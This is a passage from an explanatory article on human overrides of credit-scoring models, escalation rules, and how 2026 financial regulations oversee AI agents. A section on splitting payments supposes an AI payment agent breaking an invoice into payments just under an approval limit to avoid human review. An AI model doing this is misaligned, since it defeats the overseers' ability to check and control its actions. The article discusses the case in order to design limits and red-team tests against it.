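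Officers in the pilot received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided. To qualify for the bonus, they had to keep unsatisfactory underwriting to no more than 5% of their approvals. Officers outside the pilot kept their fixed salaries.

The officers on bonuses made 31% more loans, and the loans were about 15% larger, although the applications they received were similar in number and quality. In 17.4% of cases they approved more than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5% in the control group.

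The default rate rose by 24% with the additional lending, although the borrowers' credit scores were no worse than before. Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that the officers had ignored unfavourable soft information. Each officer gave applicants an internal risk rating that partly reflected the officer's own opinion. In the bonus group, the weight of this rating in approvals fell by two-thirds, while the weight of outside credit scores nearly doubled. The bank's risk managers noticed the defaults and recommended ending the scheme, and in 2006 all the bank's officers returned to fixed salaries.

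The bank piloted the scheme with the officers on one of two personnel computer systems left over from past mergers, rather than assigning officers at random. Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the groups' applications or loans in 2004, which makes it more likely that the scheme caused the change.

The pilot supports the concern that human choices make a model's performance hard to judge. Credit scores predicted defaults well in the control group but lost their predictive power in the bonus group. A model the researchers built to predict defaults had the same problem. It worked for loans of the usual size but failed for unusually large ones because it had no comparable loans to learn from. Someone who saw only the model's poor results might have blamed the model for a problem that began with the bonus.

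The pilot is weaker evidence for barring overrides. Before the bonus, officers used soft information to turn away weak applicants who looked good on paper, and defaults rose when they stopped. A system that used only hard information might have approved some of the same bad loans. The bank responded by changing how it paid officers and left their discretion in place.

People can also do damage by overruling a risk measure. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on its "London whale" derivatives trades in 2012, a loss investigated by staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). In February 2012, one of the bank's risk gauges had projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors* (2013), a summary of press coverage. A key risk manager dismissed the figure as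 "garbage".

The gauge did not control the trades, so a person was free to ignore it. A bank could have its software block any trade that adds to a position once the projected loss passes a set limit. That might have prevented much of this loss, but one correct warning is little evidence of how well such a limit would work in general. If most warnings were false, a limit that nobody could lift would block many sound trades.

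Such a limit also depends on the model that measures the risk. A trading desk that can switch to a model that gives a lower figure can get back under its limit without selling anything. The people who approve a new risk model should therefore not work for the desk whose limit depends on it.

### Closing the override can move discretion to the data

A major European bank tried something close to the closed design for consumer loans. Its software rejected every application with a rating worse than the cut-off, and loan officers could not override the rejection or add soft information. But they entered the customer's data themselves, and could change it and ask for a new rating as often as they liked.

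In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 loan applications the bank received between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's ratings ran from 1, the best, to 24. Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary. The bonus depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked officers against one another at least once a week.

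On 4 May 2009, one officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan. Applicants needed a rating of 11 or better at the time. The table shows what happened over the next 13 minutes.

| Time | Monthly income | Existing debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer rejects by hand |
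| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan approved |

The officer raised the debts to €19,000, got another rejection, and put them back to €10,000 within a minute. That last change is hard to read as an honest correction.

Berg and colleagues looked for a pattern beyond this one application. On 1 January 2009, the bank had tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 because of worries about the economy, but left the officers' targets unchanged. A first rating of 12, previously a pass, was now a fail, and the average number of runs for applications with that first rating rose from 1.93 to 2.76. The number hardly changed for applications with a first rating between 1 and 10, which passed under both cut-offs.

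Officers might still have been correcting mistakes, since a rejection gave them more reason to look for errors. To test this, Berg and colleagues compared default rates over the first 12 months. Under the tighter cut-off, 3.67% of loans with more than two runs defaulted, compared with 2.28% of the others. Among loans that only just passed, the rates were 10.11% and 7.83%. Under the earlier cut-off, the gap for such loans was wider, with rates of 12.15% and 7.09%. If officers had only been making the data more accurate, loans with extra runs should not have defaulted more often than others with the same final rating.

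Other details also point to manipulation:

- Defaults were higher when officers took less time over each run, which suggests that they were trying out numbers and had not gone back to check the facts.
- The changes that predicted default were reductions in debts and costs. An officer needed documents to add income or assets, but could lower debts simply by leaving some out.
- The first rating predicted default better than the improvement officers achieved afterwards.

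Only about 16% of the applications that failed on the first run had passed by the last. Berg and colleagues also did not compare the bank with one that allowed overrides, so they cannot tell whether overrides would have produced better loans. Officers with the same bonus might have used overrides to approve the same applicants.

The hidden changes were worse than overrides in one respect, though. An override leaves a record that an officer approved a loan the model had rejected. Here the bank's official systems kept only the last run, so the loan in the table looked like an ordinary approval for someone with €10,000 of debts. If the bank later trained a new model on such false data, the model might overestimate the risk of lending to people with modest debts, and honest applicants could be charged higher interest rates or refused.

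The bank checked a random sample of files after lending, but a check of the documents in a file can easily miss an omitted debt. Better evidence was available in a risk management system that had stored all 442,255 runs. Most officers did not know about the system, and the bank's risk managers had rarely used it. If they had searched it for applications with several quick runs and a shrinking debt, they could have found the problem without any power to change a loan.

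A closed design is therefore safer when officers do not supply the data. Officers at this bank made fewer extra runs for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that officers could not alter. A lender that draws income and debts directly from current accounts and a credit reference agency gives its staff less to adjust. It can also stop paying them by volume, which would remove much of the temptation to adjust the data.

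### When conditions change

Credit models are trained on past loan data, so they can fail when conditions change. For example, a model built during years of low energy prices has no data on how borrowers cope when their heating bills double. An experienced loan officer might see the problem in the first few applications. Opponents of a bar on changing individual decisions can reasonably ask who will correct the model in the months before the defaults appear.

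Defenders reply that people should make the correction for the whole portfolio and record it separately from the model's output. The European bank's tighter cut-off in 2009 was one such correction, since it applied to every new applicant. Banks make another kind for existing loans. Under the accounting standard IFRS 9, they must set aside money, called provisions, for the loan losses they expect. Folpmers (2024), a columnist for a risk managers' association, explains that banks typically estimate these losses with models based on historical data and struggle to capture emerging risks. Managers can therefore add an overlay, an adjustment on top of the model's estimate.

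Suppose the example lender has 100,000 loans and its model predicts that 4% will default, at a cost of £5,000 each. The model's provision is £20 million. Energy prices then rise sharply, and managers judge that 20,000 borrowers with high heating bills now have a 6% risk of default, which means 400 extra defaults. They add a £2 million overlay to the provision and record their reasons.

The accounts now show £20 million from the model and £2 million from the managers. A year later the lender can compare both figures with the actual losses. If the managers had changed the model's output to £22 million, nobody could tell whether the model or their judgement had been wrong. The managers' overlay does not change any customer's loan.

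Managers can misuse this discretion too, for example by shrinking an overlay to improve a poor year's profit. Supervisors have therefore examined how banks calculate overlays and who approves them. In *Overlays and in-model adjustments*, McCaul and Walter (2023) reported the findings of a first review by the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area. They named energy supply, geopolitical risks and inflation among the new dangers banks had to consider.

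The ECB then repeated the exercise for the same banks, using figures from the end of 2023. According to Banco de España, Spain's central bank, the ECB wanted to know whether provisions accounted for certain risk factors, how banks calculated their adjustments, and how they governed the process. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports that the first review produced numerous findings about individual banks. The ECB sent these to the banks with its expectations for correcting weaknesses and adopting better practices from their peers.

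British supervisors also accept adjustments of this kind. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles for managing models in *SS1/23* (2023). They cover UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. *PS6/23* (2023) records that the PRA, when finalising the principles, amended the text to acknowledge that model adjustments are an important risk management tool. According to the accountancy firm KPMG (2023), firms must have a policy for dealing with models that underperform and procedures for independent review of the adjustments.

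Regulators still have doubts about how banks use overlays. In late 2023 the EBA and the Bank of England raised explicit concerns, according to *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays* (2024). The consultancy d-fine's *Novel Challenges from "Novel Risks"* reports that the ECB has since made new risks in provisioning a supervisory priority for 2026 to 2028.

An overlay prepares the bank for losses on existing loans but does not stop it from making new bad ones. The bank has to change its model or cut-off to prevent those, and change control takes time. Suppose true risks have risen to one and a half times the predicted ones, and the bank makes 1,000 loans a month with predicted risks between 6.1% and 9.1%. If the average predicted risk is 7.6%, the average true risk is 11.4%, and the bank's expected loss is £127 per loan. Waiting three months for a new cut-off would cost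 it about £381,000. Managers could halt applications in that range at once, because a closed design keeps the stop control, but the applicants would have to wait or borrow elsewhere.

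## The case for controlling the system and referring selected cases

A lender that halts applications in a risky range could instead send them to its loan officers until the new cut-off is ready. Supporters of the middle position would build that option in from the start. Software would decide most cases, and nobody could change those outcomes during processing. A rule would send certain other cases to a person to decide. Named managers could stop the system or restrict it, for example to loans under £5,000 while staff investigate a fault.

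The main difference from a general power to override is that officers don't choose their cases. A customer can't get an exception by phoning a friendly branch manager, because the rule alone determines who gets a human decision. Officers can still misjudge the cases referred to them or take bribes, but they have no influence over the rest.

Unlike a fully closed system, this arrangement also lets an officer hear from applicants before the lender refuses them. The applicant who missed two payments while in hospital had a predicted default risk of 12%, a little above the cut-off. If the rule refers applications in that range, she can explain the missed payments straight away without having to appeal.

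Supporters also point to the cost of checking everything. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, while language-model charges made up 20% to 25%. Pan would keep human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient, and let an agent assemble documents without approval. The estimate covers only one kind of agent, and Pan concedes that the industry still needs evidence on where human checks catch serious problems.

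### What an escalation rule contains

A bank sets an escalation rule in advance. The rule must specify what triggers a referral, who receives it, how long they have to answer and what happens if nobody does.

Common triggers include:

- Uncertainty. The applicant's predicted risk is close to the cut-off, so a small error in the prediction could change the outcome.
- Amount. A mistake on a £50,000 loan usually costs more than one on a £500 loan.
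- Irreversibility. A lender can reopen a refused application, but a bank may be unable to recover an instant payment once the recipient has moved the money.
- Conflicting data. A payslip shows £2,400 a month, but the applicant's current account receives only £1,100.
- Unfamiliar cases. An applicant arrived in the country last month and has no local credit history. The model still produces a score, although it had few similar borrowers to learn from.

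A lender that refers only applications with scores near the cut-off will miss cases where the score is wrong. The applicant with a suspected forged payslip had a predicted risk of only 5%, so a rule based on the score would not refer her application, though a rule based on conflicting data could flag it.

Whoever receives a referred case needs the skill and authority to decide it, and shouldn't earn a bonus for approving loans. An odd payment might go to the fraud team and an unusual mortgage to a senior underwriter. The referral rule should also name a deputy for when the recipient is away.

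The time limit for reviewing a referred case depends on how much harm a delay does. A loan application can often wait until the next working day, but a shopper at a till will not wait ten minutes. The limit must also match the staff available. If 40 payments arrive each hour and each takes three minutes to check, the checks take two hours of staff time every hour. Two people working without a break would still fall behind whenever several payments arrived together.

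The system needs a default action for referred cases that nobody answers in time. Suppose an £8,000 payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent and the bank could not recover the money. Releasing it would mean an expected loss of £400, while holding it overnight might cost an honest customer £50 in inconvenience, so holding is the better default. If the money were a deposit on a house and a delay could cost the buyer £10,000, holding it would be more expensive, and the rule should send the payment to a second person well before the deadline.

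If unanswered cases go through by default and the reviewers are overworked, the bank can in effect stop reviewing without noticing. It should therefore count how many cases reach their deadline without an answer.

### Which loans to refer

The lender can calculate where its referral band should begin and end. The method comes from C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and set out the rule most fully in 1970. Such a machine can read a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow showed that it should reject the letter when the expected loss from its best reading is greater than the loss from rejecting it. If a misreading is ten times as bad as a rejection, the machine should reject any letter that it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

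The example lender earns £500 on a repaid loan and loses £5,000 on a default. Its best guess is to approve applicants whose chance of default, p, is below one in eleven, and to refuse the others. Either choice may be wrong, and the expected cost of error is

p × 5,000 if the lender approves

(1 − p) × 500 if it refuses

A mistaken refusal loses the lender the profit it would have made. The expected costs of wrongly approving and wrongly refusing an applicant are equal at the cut-off, at about £455, and the expected cost of error is highest there. It falls to £200 for an applicant with a 4% risk of default and to £250 for one with a 50% risk, because the lender's best guess is safer in both cases.

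Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same fixed cost, as if the person who receives it always got it right. Loan officers make mistakes, so the lender also needs to know how much a review helps. Write r for the share of the expected cost of error that a review removes, after subtracting the cost of any new mistakes. If a review costs £60, the lender should refer an application when

r × expected cost of error > 60

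If r is 15%, referral is worthwhile only when the expected cost of error is above 60/0.15, or £400. For applicants the lender would approve, that cost is 5,000p, which is above £400 when the predicted risk, p, is above 8%. For those it would refuse, the cost is 500(1 − p), which is above £400 when p is below 20%. The lender should therefore refer everyone with a predicted risk between 8% and 20%.

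| Share of error cost removed by review | Refer predicted risks between | Net gain from reviewing a case at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | −£15 |
| 15% | 8% and 20% | £8 |
| 25% | 4.8% and 52% | £54 |
| 50% | 2.4% and 76% | £167 |
| 100% | 1.2% and 88% | £395 |

If reviews remove less than about 13% of the cost of error, the lender should refer nobody, because even at the cut-off the saving is below £60. The share removed, r, can even be negative if officers introduce mistakes that cost more than the ones they correct.

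The band extends much further above the cut-off than below it because the expected cost of error falls more slowly for refusals than for approvals. For refusals, it falls by only £5 with each percentage point that risk rises above the cut-off, while for approvals it falls by £50 with each point that risk drops below it.

When r is 15%, the lender gains only £6 by reviewing the hospital applicant's case, so a slightly longer phone call would eliminate the gain. The lender would gain far more by improving the reviews than by adjusting the edges of the band.

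This calculation counts only the lender's money. If the lender also valued the harm to a wrongly refused applicant at £500, a mistaken refusal would cost £1,000. The cut-off would rise to one in six, and with an r of 15% the band would run from 8% to 60%.

The predictions must also be accurate on average. If true risks were one and a half times the predicted ones, applicants with a true risk between 8% and 20% would have predicted risks between 5.3% and 13.3%. A lender that reviewed only applicants with predicted risks above 8% would miss some of those it most needed to review, unless it also checked a random sample of cases outside the band.

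### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose reviews at the example lender remove half the cost of error, and 6,000 of its 10,000 monthly applications fall between 2.4% and 76%. Each review takes an hour, because the officer phones the applicant and checks documents. The lender would need 40 full-time reviewers, each working 150 hours a month, but it has 12.

Those 12 people can review 1,800 applications. The lender should choose those with the highest expected cost of error, since reviewing them saves the most per hour of work. Suppose 1,800 applications, those between 8% and 20%, have an expected cost of error above £400. A lender with much weaker reviewers but unlimited staff would choose the same band.

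At the edge of this band, a review saves £200 and costs £60, so one more would gain the lender almost £140. That is a good reason to hire more reviewers.

Critics can object that a bank with too few reviewers will narrow the band and present the narrower band as its assessment of risk. Managers have a clear motive to do this, since reviewers cost money every month and the savings from better decisions are hard to see.

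A bank can make this harder by recording two bands, one based on the costs and one its staff can handle. The lender in the example would then report to its risk committee that 4,200 applications a month deserved a review but did not get one. A bank can also put any change to the band through change control, and keep the decision away from the manager whose budget pays for the reviewers.

Keeping the wide band and rushing the reviews could be worse. Officers would have 1,800 hours for 6,000 files, or 18 minutes per file. Suppose a hurried review costs £18 but removes only 10% of the cost of error. An hour of hurried reviews would then gain the lender about £90 even at the cut-off, compared with £167 for one thorough review.

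### What financial authorities recommend

Several authorities published texts in 2026 that support matching human review to risk. They differ in whether they cover AI agents.

In April, three American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing models: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as covering the development, testing, monitoring and control of quantitative models. This includes credit-scoring models but not fixed rules with no statistical basis. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving", and said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI.

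The guidance could therefore cover an American bank's credit model but not an agent that uses the model's score to offer loans. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework to help the agency's examiners assess such systems. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general.

The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers, which the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out with examples:

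- Critical: systems that act with some autonomy, with serious effects that are hard to reverse. Examples are an autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions and the release of payments held for suspected fraud.
- High: systems that act under active human monitoring or carry a lot of weight in a decision, such as AI-assisted underwriting.
- Moderate: systems that support decisions that a person must approve, such as one that summarises documents for a credit memo.
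- Low: tools with no access to customer or financial data and no power to act, such as one that answers employees' general questions.

A system's risk depends more on what it can do than on how advanced it is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the OCC's example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which might pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

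The degree of human oversight also affects a system's tier, so a bank might try to make the system look safer by adding a reviewer who approves everything. The OCC warns against reducing a human role to "a nominal click". PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that reviewers must be competent, well informed, and able to reject the AI's proposal or halt it. Crowell & Moring says that records of approvals and interventions can help a bank show that its oversight works.

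The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, went into more detail about agents in its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in June 2026. The draft suggested requiring human approval for transactions above a certain value, or approval by two people. It also suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. It said firms should investigate reviewers who always agree with an agent, since they may be rubber-stamping its proposals, and agents whose proposals people keep overriding.

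The FSB published its final text on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees".

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* lists human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management among the controls firms should apply in proportion to risk. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance about AI agents.

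None of these texts gives a bank a new legal duty, though the guidelines from MAS come closest.

| Text | AI agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Excluded | Not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply |
| SAFR, an industry paper published with MAS, July 2026 | Its main subject | A proposal, not regulatory guidance |
| MAS guidelines, October 2026 | Covered, with more guidance possible | Supervisory expectations that take effect in stages, in October 2027 and October 2028 |
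| FSB sound practices, October 2026 | Covered | Not binding |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Covered | A guide for examiners that creates no new requirements |

A firm that ignores a MAS guideline commits no offence, but MAS can take this into account when assessing the firm's risk. Crowell & Moring note that US examiners can't issue a formal demand for correction just because a bank departs from the OCC's framework. The examiners must find a breach of law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk.

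Existing laws still bind banks that use AI. If an AI agent sends a consumer's money to the wrong person, for example, the bank may be liable under Regulation E, the US rules on electronic transfers. Crowell & Moring says it remains unclear how those rules apply when customers give their own agents access to an account.

### One payment, step by step

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) developed Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with banks and technology firms. SAFR is for agents that, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), act too fast for people to intervene in practice, so the safeguards operate while the agent is working. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes three parts: what the system may do, how the bank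 assesses a proposed action before it takes effect, and what records it keeps. Fintech News Singapore adds that the framework sets out how firms can trigger human review.

To see how the checks could work, suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent receives an £18,000 invoice from a timber merchant and proposes a payment.

1. The bank establishes which agent is making the request, whom it represents and what it may do. The company has allowed it to pay existing suppliers up to £25,000 at a time. A payment to a new supplier would fail at this point.

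2. Before any money moves, software compares the proposal with the company's limits and the bank's own rules. The amount is acceptable and the invoice matches a delivery. But the account number differs from the one the company used for its last 11 payments to the merchant, which may mean that the invoice is forged. This conflict triggers a human review.

3. The bank holds the payment and alerts the company's finance manager, who has four hours to respond. She phones the merchant on a number she already had, learns that it has not changed its bank account, and rejects the payment. If she had not answered, the payment would have lapsed. A supplier can usually wait another day, but the company might never recover money it had sent to a fraudster.

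4. The bank keeps a record of the proposal, the limits in force, the result of each check and the manager's decision. An auditor can use it to establish whether the agent stayed within its authority and whether the review began when it should have.

The first step is currently difficult. MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun said in November that many financial institutions had no agreed terms or channels for customers' agents. A bank can't tell whether an agent has the customer's full authority or is following instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would give banks this information.

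MAS will also set up a sandbox, a controlled environment for testing agents that make payments and manage companies' cash. For cash management, companies will set their agents' instructions, and banks will decide the terms for accepting each one.

### Splitting a payment to avoid approval

An approval limit is easy to avoid if it applies to each payment separately. Suppose a person must approve any payment above £10,000, and an agent has to settle a £48,000 invoice by the end of the day. It could send five payments of £9,600, and nobody would see any of them beforehand.

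If the agent's goal is to pay the invoice on time and approval takes hours, it could split the payment to meet that goal without being malicious. The FSB warns in its final text that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the FSB's warning that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An agent that respected a limit during testing might therefore find a way around it later.

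People behave in similar ways. Loan officers at the European bank that barred overrides kept changing applicants' data until some of the applications passed.

A bank can respond by applying the limit to totals. If a person must approve any payment that takes the day's total to one recipient above £10,000, the second payment of £9,600 triggers a review. The agent could still divide the money among several recipients or pass some of the work to other agents, so the bank also needs a limit for the whole account.

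An account limit caps the damage even if the bank has not foreseen how an agent might split its payments. Suppose an account can send no more than £20,000 a day without approval, and staff examine the records every three days. Agents can then move no more than £60,000 from the account before staff check the records, however many agents are involved.

The limit will also catch legitimate payments. A company that pays 30 suppliers £1,500 each on the last day of the month would exceed it by £25,000. Its finance manager could approve the whole list in advance, provided that the agent can't change it afterwards. This would take less time than reviewing each payment.

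The bank should also record payments that an agent proposes but doesn't complete. If an agent proposes a £12,000 payment, cancels it when it is held, and then sends two payments of £6,000, the completed payments look ordinary, but the full record shows that the agent avoided a review. Under the OCC's framework, examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result seems reasonable. A bank that forbids splitting payments should therefore not excuse it just because the supplier received the right amount.

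Banks can look for this behaviour before launch. The FSB's draft recommends red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. A tester could give the agent the £48,000 invoice, a tight deadline and a slow approver, and see what it does.

Small, repeated errors are harder to stop with approval limits. An agent that sends £3,000 to the wrong account every working day stays below both limits above, and after three weeks it has misdirected £45,000. Lowering the limits enough to catch it would send many more ordinary payments to reviewers, so the bank has to find such errors by comparing payments with invoices afterwards.

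## Do overrides improve lending decisions?

The example lender should not refer anyone for a £60 review unless it removes at least about 13% of the expected cost of error. Few studies measure how much of that cost a review removes. Some compare people with a machine, but this doesn't measure the effect of a review, because an officer who can override a model also sees its recommendation.

### Underwriters against a machine

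A large experiment began in late 2012 at an American company that buys car loans from dealers. The company randomly assigned each application either to an underwriter (an employee who assesses applications) or to a system that did the underwriter's whole job. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than the underwriters' loans.

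Those are relative figures. A preliminary draft, *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), gives a default rate of about 23.5% for the underwriters' loans, so the system avoided about 1.6 defaults per 100 loans. The system also charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher. Underwriters had a reason to bid low because their commission depended partly on winning loans.

The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. The system had its largest advantage, earning 20.8% more, on borrowers with low credit scores, high debts relative to income and a past bankruptcy. This counts against the idea that borrowers with complicated histories always need a person, since the system had the main facts about these borrowers on record and could weigh them together.

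The draft covers about 140,000 loans that the company made, roughly half by each method. It leaves out applications that the company refused or lost to other bidders, so nobody can tell how many good borrowers each method turned away. About half the loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate their remaining payments. For loans whose full term had passed, the profit gap was similar, at 9.5%.

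The bigger limitation is that the underwriters worked without the system's advice, so the experiment shows only what happened when this company replaced people with the system. An underwriter who could see the system's decision and reverse it might have done better or worse than either alone.

### A slider for adjusting the model

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested something closer to an override. They worked with 428 trade creditors, suppliers that let business customers pay later, who all used an online service whose model predicted late payment and recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower that limit, and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information.

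Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model's recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit from some customers to others without extending more overall. Their customers' payment records and credit scores then improved more than those of the control group's customers.

All of the improvement in credit risk came from very opaque private firms, meaning those with no public accounts or social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no measurable difference. Costello and colleagues conclude that models can now use much of the information that once gave an advantage to lenders who knew their customers.

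Where suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made credit risk worse. But those suppliers also won more orders afterwards, so they may have accepted some late payment in return for sales. The model predicted only late payment and could not weigh it against sales. A bank faces the same difficulty when it judges an officer who lends on generous terms to a business that also keeps large deposits with the bank.

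Suppliers without the slider could still ignore the model, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. It ran for a fairly short time, and its results for trade credit may not apply to bank loans. Costello also sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the service.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers decided on applications from 2016 to 2020, and software alone decided on them from 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired experienced loan officers from other lenders and gave them the final say.

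It had two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more the software could charge risky borrowers to cover expected losses on their loans. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of customers, whom it found harder to judge from records alone.

The current model uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approving or refusing each application and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer spends about half an hour online with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application, makes the decision, and records the reasons.

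Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 60.9% of them, so low-side overrides were routine at this company. On average, the officers also lent more than the model suggested, for longer terms and at lower rates.

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
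| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

To measure an officer's contribution to a loan, the researchers took the actual profit, subtracted their estimate of what the model's recommendation would have earned, and divided by the amount borrowed. The average contribution was 0.209%, or 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. Their worst decisions also lost more than their best ones gained, with contributions ranging from −23.6% to 11.4% even after the researchers capped the most extreme results.

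Officers tended to add more when they had learned something that wasn't in the model's data. One noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another found that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. Officers' contributions were larger on loans with notes like these, or with a referral from an existing client or an acquaintance.

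Officers added less, or did harm, when the borrower came from their own home province, when the employee who prepared the application worked in a remote region that officers seldom visited, or when they had fallen behind colleagues in the number of approvals. The company showed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

Officers did worst with borrowers who already owed money to other lenders. Chen and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs better. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". Officers also did worse during the busiest hours of the day, around public holidays, and when they asked for documents that the model had already processed.

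In July 2024 the company began evaluating officers on defaults as well as approvals. After that, home ties and remote offices did less harm, while pressure from colleagues, distrust of the model and tiredness did more. The company reorganised its loan department around the same time, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these changes.

### Testing the profit estimate

An officer decided every one of these loans, so nobody can observe what they would have earned on the model's terms. The average gain of 0.209% therefore depends on how Chen and colleagues estimated those earnings.

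The researchers assumed that a borrower with a smaller credit limit would have borrowed proportionately less. In their worked example, this assumption halves the amount borrowed. The model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, but the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. Because the model's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 under the model, even though its limit would have covered the full 100,000.

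But the model's limit would have covered the full 100,000. The table's last column doubles the model's loan to show the result if the borrower had drawn the same amount either way.

| | Officer's loan | Model's loan, half as large | Model's loan, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount drawn | 100,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Profit | 5,933 yuan | 3,491 yuan | 6,982 yuan |
| Profit per 100 yuan lent | 5.93 yuan | 6.98 yuan | 6.98 yuan |
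| Officer's contribution | | +2.44% | −1.05% |

Measured per yuan lent, the officer's contribution changes from a gain to a loss. The model's loan earns more per yuan because its interest rate is higher, and the officer's loan earns more in total only because it is twice as large.

Chen and colleagues have some support for their assumption, since borrowers with higher limits drew almost proportionally more across the sample. But officers presumably gave higher limits to people who wanted to borrow more, so this doesn't show that a lower limit would have reduced borrowing by the same proportion.

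The pattern in the example holds more widely. Differences in the amount lent explained about 37% of the variation in officers' contributions, while differences in interest rates explained about 4%. Officers who overrode a refusal seemed to add 1.75 percentage points more than those who approved a loan the model also favoured, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the amount, rate and term.

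The researchers also repeated their analysis assuming that borrowers would have drawn the same amount, up to the model's limit. They reported how this changed the influences on the average contribution, but not whether the average was still positive. The table gives the influences in percentage points of the amount borrowed. "Unclear" means that the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

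| Circumstance | Borrowing falls with the limit | Borrowing stays the same where possible |
|---|---|---|
| Long note by the officer | +0.29 | Unclear |
| Note on business prospects | Unclear | Unclear |
| Note on family support | +0.36 | Unclear |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Borrower from the officer's home province | −1.17 | −0.89 |
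| Application prepared in a remote region | −0.56 | −0.41 |
| Officer behind colleagues on approvals | −0.64 | −0.41 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.44 | −0.57 |
| Officer asks for documents already processed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Busiest hours | −0.24 | Unclear |
| Around public holidays | −0.34 | Unclear |

The evidence is therefore stronger on what makes overrides harmful than on what makes them useful. Favouring people from home did damage under both assumptions. But an officer who hears about supportive daughters may simply lend more, which usually looks like adding value under the original assumption.

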